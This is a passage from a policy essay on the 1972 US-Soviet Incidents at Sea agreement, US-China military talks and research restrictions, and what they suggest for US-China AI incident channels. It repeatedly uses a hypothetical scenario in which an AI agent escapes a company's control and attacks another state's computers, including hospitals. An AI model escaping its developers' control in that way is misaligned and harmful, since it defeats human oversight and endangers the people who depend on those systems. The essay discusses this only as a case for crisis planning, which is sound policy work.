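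A Soviet captain gave an American delegate another reason at a reception in 1971. He said the Soviet navy had grown so fast that it had put officers in their early thirties in command of new missile ships. It wasn't sure of their judgement and wanted rules partly to restrain them.

### What the navies agreed

FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions, and ships spying on others must keep a safe distance.
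- Ships manoeuvring near each other must use accepted international signals.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks on the other side, and ships must not shine lights at the other side's bridge. A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.
- Each side should normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement's rule on distance doesn't set a fixed minimum. The Soviet delegation wanted one, but the Americans refused because it would have made spying harder and might have affected negotiations on the law of the sea. During the first year, the navies worked out special signals that let a captain show what he was about to do.

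Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and officers from the US and Soviet navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

Many of the agreement's rules were already familiar to sailors. Zumwalt considered them "little more than a reaffirmation" of existing collision-avoidance rules, according to The Diplomat's *South China Sea Conflict Escalation and Miscalculation Myths* (2015). The article argues that the two navies expected to keep breaking normal practice when it suited them and wanted to do so safely. Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian of naval diplomacy, likewise thinks the agreement changed the form of the confrontation but left the tension unchanged. That description is fair, and the case for such agreements as crisis preparation doesn't depend on their reducing tension.

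### Did it reduce the number of incidents?

The usual figures are 100 incidents a year before the agreement and 40 a year two years after it took effect. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), Pete Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, repeats them from a retired admiral.

The agreement doesn't account for the whole drop in incidents. Redden and Saunders report that incidents had already fallen sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement existed, and rose again in 1970 as the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships. A count that starts in a bad year will therefore exaggerate the agreement's effect. The improvement in relations that produced the agreement would probably have reduced harassment anyway.

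It is also unclear which encounters the figures include. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea* by the naval historian David Winkler, which runs to 2016, lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972. That is about seven a year for Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces together. Either Winkler's list leaves a lot out, or the figure of 40 includes much milder encounters. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) still called for a first step towards a systematic assessment of how well such arrangements work.

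Changes in particular habits are better evidence. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Winkler (2022) quotes these remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Better relations would not explain these changes, because relations in 1983 were terrible.

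### October 1973

The agreement was 16 months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The American and Soviet fleets in the eastern Mediterranean backed opposite sides. By the end of October, the Soviet squadron had grown from 52 vessels to 97, including 23 submarines, and the American Sixth Fleet from 48 to 60, according to The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012).

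Soviet ships followed the Americans so aggressively that the Sixth Fleet's commander, Daniel Murphy, signalled his Soviet counterpart, Yevgeni Volobuyev, asking him to respect the ban on pointing guns and missiles. Murphy put the chance of a Soviet first strike at 40%. If fighting broke out, Volobuyev planned to hit the American carriers before they could launch their aircraft.

The agreement therefore gave Murphy something specific to ask for, in terms that both commanders had already accepted. It isn't clear how much he got. Using Soviet sources, Goldstein and Zhukov (2004) found in *A Tale of Two Fleets* that the Soviet squadron began intense exercises in attacking the American carrier groups on 26 October, a day after the fighting on land stopped. Such exercises are hard to reconcile with a ban on simulated attacks. Volobuyev had also been trying to make the Americans nervous. His crews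 dropped a grenade in the water as if signalling to a submarine, so that the Americans would waste effort searching for one.

Pedrozo partly credits the agreement for the absence of a serious incident between the two navies. It may have prevented a collision that tired crews would have misread. But each commander still thought the other might shoot first, and the crisis ended because Kissinger pressed Israel to spare the Egyptian army it had surrounded.

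### Admirals who kept meeting

When the Soviet delegation arrived in Washington in May 1973 for the first annual review, its luggage had missed a connecting flight. Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, and his American host, John Weinel, replied on impulse that his people hadn't finished searching it. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

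The reviews faced a harder test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times around the *Harlan County*, an American ship sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the meeting existed to deal with such complaints, and that missing it might let the Soviets call the agreement void. The Americans went, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. The Americans declined the lavish social programme outside the capital.

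In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" and the Soviets stopped. By then the reviews were the only direct contact between the two armed forces, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. Washington caused the longest delay in these years when it postponed the 1985 review by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

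All four links held in 1983. The channel existed, it had survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, someone used it in an emergency, and the Soviet navy changed what it was doing. The evidence is mostly American admirals' recollections, but several of them agree.

But the 1983 message was easy to act on. Soviet admirals could check the American account with their own captains, and they gave up little by stopping. In the hypothetical emergency, State B has to rely on facts that only State A has.

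The Soviet navy also had its own reason to protect the agreement, because no other branch of the Soviet armed forces had such a relationship with its American counterpart, and this raised the navy's standing at home. Privacy also helped. The US Navy stamped papers for the reviews "for US-USSR eyes only", and at one meeting in the mid-1980s a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said he would be punished. Winkler describes the meeting in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute and doubts that a Chinese admiral would do the same now, when videos of dangerous flying appear online.

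The agreement has not prevented every dangerous encounter, even between its original members. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American warships in the Black Sea. The American ships had entered waters claimed by the Soviet Union to test that claim. In 2016, Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook*. Officers from the two countries still met to review the agreement in July 2017, though some meetings have been several years apart, according to a 2018 article by the historian Richard Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute.

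### Two Russian submarines

Practice with foreigners might also make a government more willing to accept their help. Two accidents involving Russian submarines, five years apart, seem to offer a test of this idea.

| | *Kursk*, August 2000 | AS-28, August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Nuclear-powered submarine with 118 aboard | Small rescue submarine with seven aboard |
| Accident | Explosions sank it in the Barents Sea | Nets and cables trapped it off Kamchatka |
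| Foreign help | Moscow accepted it after four days | Moscow asked for it within about a day |
| Earlier practice | Little with Western rescuers | A rescue agreement with NATO in 2003 and a joint exercise in June 2005 |
| Outcome | Everyone died | A British remote-controlled vehicle cut it free, and everyone lived |

The exercises probably helped in 2005. Russian officers knew which navies had suitable vehicles, and the British knew roughly what they would have to cut and how to work from a Russian ship.

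But a lot else had changed. President Putin had stayed on holiday for days while the *Kursk* lay on the seabed, and his government learned from the public anger how much delay could hurt it. In 2005 the navy knew the crew was alive and how quickly their air was running out. The AS-28 also held fewer secrets than the *Kursk*, one of Russia's most powerful submarines. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the exercises. The delay in 2000 may not have caused any deaths, since the 23 men who survived the explosions probably died within hours.

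The *Kursk* is closer to the invented emergency than the AS-28 is. No one suspected the British of trapping the AS-28, but senior Russian officers suggested early on that a foreign submarine had collided with the *Kursk*, so accepting Western help meant letting in the countries under suspicion.

### Consultations without rules

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks about safety at sea. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War. The agreement copied the annual meetings of the 1972 agreement, but not its detailed rules or signals. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans came to discuss how crews could avoid collisions, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

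On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) reports that calls from Washington on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered. Officials reviewed the collision under the 1998 agreement at a special meeting in Guam that September, too late to help during the incident.

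In 2014 the two ministries adopted rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks taken from the 1972 text, and they added rules for aircraft a year later. Dangerous encounters continued, which suggests that missing rules were not the only problem.

Redden and Saunders had offered an explanation in 2012. China considers American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast illegal, and its crews deliberately take risks to make the Americans stop. In contrast, by 1972 the Soviet Union had its own spy ships off the American coast and wanted them left alone. A rule against dangerous behaviour does much less when one side is using the danger to put pressure on the other than when both want to avoid it.

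Pedrozo adds that Chinese civilian vessels do much of the harassing. In March 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. Rules that bind only navies would not cover the cargo ships.

The talks have been easy to stop, too. In August 2022 China cancelled a planned meeting under the 1998 agreement after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Xi promised President Biden in November 2023 to reopen military channels, and the two sides met again in Honolulu the following April. Winkler suggests that the 1972 agreement lasted better because its signatories acted for their governments, whereas the 1998 agreement was between two ministries. Signing at a higher level might help a little, but Chinese leaders chose to break off these talks, and they could do so under a higher-level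 agreement too.

### Which parts would work for AI?

A naval captain can see the ship that is coming too close, recognise its flag, and know that a government gave its crew their orders. In an AI incident, a state may be unable to identify who is responsible or which country they belong to, and there may have been no government orders. In the invented emergency, State B's engineers trace the traffic to servers in State A, but a criminal could have rented those servers, and nobody in A's government gave an order.

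| Part of the 1972 agreement | What made it work at sea | What happens with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Both crews could see a breach | The victim may notice nothing for days |
| Signals | Captains wanted the other side to understand them | An escaped agent has no captain, and may carry no sign of who built it |
| Naval attachés | Each navy could question its own crews | A company holds the records and may want to consult its lawyers |
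| Annual review | Officers could admit mistakes in private | Engineers could do the same, if their companies let them attend |

The review seems the easiest part to borrow because it doesn't have to happen quickly. Engineers could spend months going through a company's records to work out how an agent escaped control. Over several years, State B would also learn whether State A's initial accounts of incidents were usually accurate. That would help B judge the next call, although a government planning an attack could report small accidents honestly first.

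The agreement's rules are harder to adapt. Suppose its ban on simulated attacks were rewritten as "Neither side's AI agents shall attack, or practise attacking, the other side's essential computer systems." At sea, a gun pointed at a ship is visible and has few purposes besides attacking or threatening it. An agent looking for weaknesses in a hospital's computers might belong to a spy, a thief or a security company that the hospital hired. Governments also value spying on each other's networks, and the United States refused a fixed minimum distance at sea partly to protect its spying. Above all, the rule is aimed at deliberate acts. State A would have broken it by accident, and B could not tell from the breach whether A had meant to.

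An AI version of the rule on notice might require each side to give three to five days' notice of any test in which an agent might reach computers outside the test. A navy can give useful notice because it knows when it will fire missiles into a patch of ocean, but a company doesn't know in advance which test will go wrong. Suppose companies in one country run 2,000 tests of agents a day and one test in 100,000 ends in an escape. If they gave notice of every test, they would send 100,000 notices for each escape, which would happen about once every 50 days. A rival would also learn from the notices what the companies were working on.

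Notice after an incident makes more sense. A company that lost control of an agent would have an hour to tell its own government, which would pass on the agent's known locations and a way to block it. This is closer to the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, than to the 1972 agreement. Like that convention, it relies on whoever had the accident to report it.

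### Proposals for AI incidents

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 agreement. It would cover military systems that act without direct human control, particularly at sea and in the air. It would aim to keep a drone's mistake from escalating and to reduce doubt about whether its actions were intended.

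The naval model fits best here, because a robot boat is visible and a navy owns it. The old dispute over distance would still return, though. An experienced captain can judge what "well clear" means in a given sea, but an engineer programming a boat needs a number, or at least a formula. The Soviet Union asked for a fixed distance in 1971, and Moss argues that fixed distances might now prevent some close passes by aircraft. The proposal wouldn't cover the agent in the invented emergency, because that agent escaped from a company and isn't a vessel.

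Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published in September 2026 as American and Chinese officials prepared to meet, proposed a standing dialogue with four functions:

1. agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
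4. consulting afterwards to review what happened

Godek and Elmgren drew on the 1998 consultations with China, not the 1972 rules. The 1998 talks have resumed after each interruption, though the events of 2001 and 2022 may make them seem an odd choice. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. They also want the working groups to include industry representatives, who hold the facts. The incident channel that the two governments announced that month covers part of the third function, though the governments have yet to publish any procedures.

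The record since 1998 suggests that the first and fourth functions are the most achievable, and that the third will fail first in a serious quarrel. Elmgren and Koh, writing a few months earlier, proposed reducing that danger by having civilian agencies handle notification, since military channels seem especially vulnerable to political shocks. They suggested that the State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests leading companies' models. They also wanted the line used regularly between emergencies. A call on the existing line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, so State A's seven o'clock warning would be delayed by two days.

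Elmgren and Koh's channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts, not discussion of blame. Beijing might find it easier to answer, because doing so would concede nothing. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go to other channels. At seven in the morning, though, B can't yet say whether the agent is a hostile act. If B's ministers suspect that it is, they may ignore the technical channel while A's engineers are using it to explain how to block the agent. The two governments would need to agree beforehand to keep the technical channel open until they know the cause, even if their diplomats are trading accusations.

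## How do restrictions on scientific exchange affect AI safety contacts?

The working groups that Godek and Elmgren propose would need American and Chinese engineers to be able to travel, look at each other's data and work with each other's employers. Since 2018 both governments have made this harder, mostly to protect technology, and neither has announced a general exception for AI safety.

### The American rules

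Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979 that gave U.S. and Chinese agencies a framework for joint projects. The two governments usually renewed it every five years, but in August 2023 and February 2024 they agreed only to six-month extensions, according to the South China Morning Post. In December 2024 they renewed it until August 2029 with a narrower scope. It now covers only basic research and excludes AI and quantum computing, according to The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. American agencies therefore can't use it for joint tests of AI models. Private scientists never needed it, and the incident channel announced in September 2026 doesn't depend on it.

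Blacklists do more to limit contact. Three of them include organisations that work on AI:

| List | Some of the Chinese organisations on it | What listing does |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zhipu AI | Exporters need a licence to send them controlled American technology |
| Pentagon's Section 1286 list | Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Chinese Academy of Sciences | The Pentagon can't fund basic research done with them |
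| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | Alibaba, Baidu | The Pentagon can't contract with them directly |

The Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities to a blacklist in July 2026, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. The University of Illinois told its researchers that the same update added the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

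Several of these organisations have been involved in AI safety contacts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the March 2024 meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines. Washington put the academy on the Entity List a year later. Fudan hosted the March 2026 workshop on rules for advanced models. Zeng Yi, China's first nominee to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

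In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, said it would ban the use of its funds for work with organisations on 12 such lists. It plans to apply the ban during the fiscal year that began in October. Leaders of NSF projects also couldn't hold a post at a listed organisation or take research money from one, according to Ohio State University. The ban covers employees of listed organisations too, according to North Dakota State University's *NSF Alert* (2026). That makes it stricter than many European governments' rules on Russia, which spare individual scientists.

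The NSF had taken a different view two years earlier, when its head of research security, Rebecca Keiser, introduced a system for judging proposals case by case and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*).

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broader rule, which would bar grant money from any collaboration with countries that Washington treats as adversaries unless a law or a political appointee allows it. Critics quoted in Zhang's *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (2026) say the rule would cover projects with many members, so a single Chinese partner could force American grant-holders to leave a large consortium. The Biophysical Society points out that researchers would also need an agency's express approval to spend grant money on attending a conference.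 Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, and the budget director reportedly doesn't plan to apply it before January, according to Zhang's *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (2026).

Congress has considered going further. The House passed the SAFE Research Act in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final defence act, according to Harvard's *Congress Wraps Up 2025* (2025). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), introduced another bill in May 2026. Zhang reports that it would stop researchers from working with any listed organisation while they held a federal grant, but the committee's summary mentions only federally funded work. On Zhang's reading, a professor with an NSF grant for robotics couldn't test a model with Alibaba's engineers even if a charity paid for it. The bill counts visiting posts,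 joint supervision of students, and access to datasets or software as collaboration.

Visa rules are less settled. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military. By that September, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it. In May 2025 the department threatened to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students. The government then tried to limit most student and exchange visas to four years, less time than many doctorates take, but a federal judge struck down the limit on 16 November 2026 (Rahman 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*).

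Scientific organisations have added restrictions of their own and then withdrawn or narrowed them. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers, and reversed the decision within days. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, told authors that it couldn't provide services such as peer review to sanctioned institutions, and linked to a database that included many Chinese companies. China's main association of scientists said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers then said they had linked to a much broader list than the law required, and narrowed the rule.

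### The Chinese rules

China's restrictions are harder to describe because officials often issue them privately. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain them to gain leverage over Beijing. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The next month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

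Chinese law also requires companies to pass a security review before they send "important data" abroad, and the 2021 Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to any documents or data that bear on national security, without clearly defining them. In 2024 regulators slightly relaxed the rules on sending data abroad by exempting data produced in academic cooperation, as long as it contains no personal information or important data. An engineer who wants to show an American the records of a failed test would still have to decide whether they are "important", and could face a spying charge if that decision is wrong.

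In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers some models, agents and computing clusters, but exempts technology that is public through papers or open-source releases. It wouldn't stop foreigners from using a Chinese model through a website or app. AsiaOne reported that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. In the meantime, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

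### What researchers have measured

Most studies of such restrictions look at the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department prosecuted some people for stealing secrets, but also many academics for failing to disclose Chinese posts or grants. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that courts had convicted only about a quarter of those charged. When the department ended the programme, it admitted that many people had come to think it held those with Chinese ties to a different standard.

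For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the last months of the Initiative. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, but many did leave. According to a Stanford summary of data on scientists' changes of address, departures rose 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so the rise also includes the effects of the pandemic and China's efforts to recruit scientists.

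Better-controlled studies find smaller effects. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, during which the National Institutes of Health began investigating grant-holders' foreign ties. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the measure of productivity included citations as well as papers. Comparing these two groups should cancel out anything that hurt all international work equally, such as closed borders.

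In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn and colleagues used publications and CVs from across science and engineering to make similar comparisons:

- Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme.
- Those who did come became 4% less likely to stay after graduating.
- Hostility towards China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.
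- Scientists in China cited American work much less, but the average productivity of researchers in China didn't fall.

The first of these findings may matter most in an emergency, though its effects would take years to appear. Hecker's links with China's weapons scientists went back to two young physicists who had shared a research group in Copenhagen, and many such friendships start in graduate school. Some of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries, so an American engineer in 2040 may have to reach Beijing through an intermediary in a country such as Canada.

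There are fewer figures on AI. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found about four times as many American–Chinese AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, but the number grew only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. Wired counted 134 papers written jointly by researchers from the two countries at NeurIPS in 2024, out of 4,497 (3.0%), and 141 out of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. AI seems to have suffered less than the life sciences, perhaps because American companies pay so well. None of these counts separates safety research from other AI research.

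### Evidence about safety researchers

No one has published a count of AI safety researchers who were refused visas or forbidden to travel, and the individual cases are few. The Wall Street Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, turned down an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, where American visa rules did not apply.

NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because some participants had struggled to get American visas, although it made the change for all its authors and not for safety researchers in particular. It is less clear whether visas affected where AI safety dialogues met. The first four International Dialogues on AI Safety took place outside the United States, in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and other groups met in Munich and Singapore. Some of these places may have been chosen for other reasons. A big security conference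 brings many of the same people to Munich every February, and Singapore's government wanted to host.

The restrictions haven't stopped senior scientists from meeting. They probably have a greater effect on the younger engineers who run the tests, because a famous professor can get an invitation, a lawyer and charity funding more easily than a doctoral student can. These engineers are also the people State B would most need to reach on the morning of the hypothetical emergency.

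### The case for restrictions

The restrictions respond to a real problem. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While setting up a company in China, he had copied thousands of pages about the computers Google uses to train its AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2018 that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities over a decade, some of whom hid their military connections.

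If Moolenaar's committee is right, joint research has helped China's military more directly. In 2025 the committee counted about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that Pentagon-funded researchers had written with Chinese partners, and said that more than half involved institutions tied to China's defence industry. House Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) describes more than 700 pages of investigators' records on NSF grant-holders, which the committee released in October 2026. The records document undisclosed Chinese posts and pay. A funder can't judge the risk of a partnership it doesn't know about, though hiding a salary isn't the same as passing on secrets. Six days after the release, the committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2026) reported that Pentagon audits had led universities to end more than 80 collaborations. Ro Khanna,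 a Democrat on the committee, shares the Republicans' worry. He told a hearing that "sensitive AI" must not reach China's military, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

Some also complain that scientific exchange is unfair. Chinese scientists can read almost anything that Americans publish, while China cut back foreign access to its main database of academic papers in 2023. But the imbalance is often reversed for AI models, since DeepSeek's are open and the strongest American ones aren't.

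Safety research can also cause harm. A team that finds a reliable way past a model's safeguards has found a method attackers could use, and RAND warns that safety methods can make AI more capable. But the security case doesn't establish that bans on joint research would have prevented the worst losses. Ding was an employee with a pass to the building, so rules about grants would not have stopped him.

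### Exempting safety research

A broad exemption for safety research would protect the most contact, but researchers could relabel almost any project as safety, and officials would have to read each proposal to check. The budget office's rule would let a political appointee decide on exceptions. A similar law, the Wolf Amendment of 2011, restricts NASA's cooperation with China but permits exceptions. One analysis that Zhang cites found that the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from even proposing joint projects.

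An exemption for named activities would be easier to run. It could cover joint tests of models that anyone can download, work on definitions of an AI incident, and meetings to review past incidents. An NSF-funded professor and an Alibaba engineer could then grade the same 200 answers together without either seeing an unreleased model. The United States would still reveal to Alibaba how Americans test models. Projects just outside the list would also become harder to defend, because a university could no longer say that the rules were unclear.

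Researchers at China's Fudan University have made a similar proposal, calling for continued dialogue and clear boundaries between security and development (Chen 2026, *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*). The South China Morning Post published its article about them on 23 July 2026, the same day the Pentagon issued the list that includes Fudan.

### Keeping to published work

American export controls exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and China's draft exempts technology that is already public. If American and Chinese engineers discussed only published papers and downloadable models, they would break few of either country's rules, and neither government would have to approve a new exemption.

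Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argues that research funded under the budget office's rule would lose its exemption from export controls, because the exemption depends on scientists being free to share the work. Militaries can also use research once it is published. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built an intelligence tool on Meta's downloadable Llama model without needing an American partner.

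The restrictions do more harm in an emergency, when the states need to share unpublished material. State A may want to send State B samples of an escaped agent's files and explain how to block it. If the agent runs on an unreleased model, somebody will ask whether this counts as exporting controlled technology, and a licence can take weeks. Each government could prepare by issuing a standing licence for whatever the other side needs to stop an escaped agent. They would have to trust an official to decide quickly what that includes, and a determined spy might ask for more than was needed. But the licence would apply only during an incident, when keeping hospitals working matters more than preventing a few details from leaking.

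### Meeting in third countries

Moving a meeting to Singapore or Geneva avoids American visa rules, but it doesn't help people China won't allow to leave. Suppose a joint test needs five particular Chinese engineers, and each has an 80% chance of permission to travel and, separately, an 80% chance of an American visa. The chance that all five reach California is 0.64 to the fifth power, or about 11%. If Singapore admits 95% of such visitors, the chance rises to about 25%. Even a country that admitted everyone would raise it only to 33%, because the engineers would still need China's permission to travel.

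Holding the test in China would avoid exit permits, and the Stanford nuclear programme moved most of its meetings there after 2013. The Americans would then have to get visas and persuade their employers to let them go. A company that worries about theft will probably send them with empty laptops, which is fine for discussing definitions but awkward for testing a model.

Third-country meetings are also expensive, and under the budget office's rule American academics would need approval to spend grant money on them. Charities can pay instead, as they did for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Video calls cost almost nothing and need no visa, so they could keep a team in contact between meetings. Chinese data rules would still apply to anything engineers showed on screen, and people who suspect someone is listening are unlikely to describe their own company's mistakes.

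## Who should take part in peacetime contacts, and what should they work on?

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments' experts should meet. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China's co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a Chinese summary in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The White House (2024) said the other Chinese participants came from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

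The United States and China came to the Geneva talks on AI for different reasons. An American official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* expected the two sides to exchange views on technical risks, without trying to reach an agreement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares Beijing's approach to earlier climate talks, which served partly to steady the wider relationship. In Geneva the Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chips. Both called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

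Commentators disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, an analysis of the two countries' bureaucracies, says that generalists staffed the channel and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". According to Project Syndicate, Chhabra and Center worked mainly on policy for emerging technologies. They would have seemed technical compared with a regional diplomat, but not compared with someone who tests models. China also sent officials from agencies that write AI rules, so the mismatch was probably greater between the leaders than between the delegations as a whole.

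Former officials have drawn mixed lessons. Center voiced doubts about the September 2026 summit in an NPR interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026). Others told Chow (2026), for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That insight is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it may also make the Chinese say less.

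### Technical skill or political access

MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to send senior officials together with technical experts from its own agencies. The Asia Society's analysis suggests this will be difficult, because in both countries the people who understand advanced models have little power over them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the US government's deepest expertise in testing. Five leading companies voluntarily let it test their models, but it can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. CAISI's Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes with no authority to negotiate. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it can't direct the security agencies or the armed forces.

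Sending someone powerful has a drawback too. Before the September talks, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that sending him would make the first meeting political.

The best evidence for access comes from 2020, when parts of China's military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several US–China dialogues, that Chinese officials raised the fear through unofficial talks with American institutions. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. If this is right, all four links held. But the account depends on one unnamed person's memory, and Chinese officials chose to send the message. Passing it on also required participants who could reach the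 Pentagon, and the reply went over an official telephone line.

Founders Pledge cites Evangelista's finding that, at times during the Cold War, American scientists knew more about the risks while Soviet scientists had better access to leaders. It is more realistic to make sure that an AI engineer knows an official who can reach someone with authority than to count on finding one engineer who has both the knowledge and direct access to Xi.

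### Officials, academics or company staff

Private experts can discuss ideas without committing a government to them. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), guidance for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a dialogue made up mainly of private participants with technical backgrounds. But these people may have little influence at home. Guest and colleagues suggest making this clear from the start, so that nobody feels betrayed when a participant's employer does the opposite of what the participant recommended. Private experts can also damage their careers by appearing to negotiate with an adversary. In the United States, a 1799 law makes some unauthorised negotiations a crime.

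Company engineers know the most about how their own systems fail, but they have commercial secrets to protect. Guest and colleagues warn that discussing safety can spread methods for building more capable AI, and suggest a rule against sharing technical specifics. But State B's engineers need specifics to stop an escaped agent, so such a rule would defeat the purpose of crisis preparation. Participants could instead discuss specifics only for models that anyone can download.

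Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that governments should keep control of the talks but ask companies and scientists what to discuss. Kimmel proposes a public call for comments, like the one the US government issued that year about a trade board. This would gather knowledge with little effort, but it wouldn't put American and Chinese engineers in contact with each other.

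### The same people or wider circles

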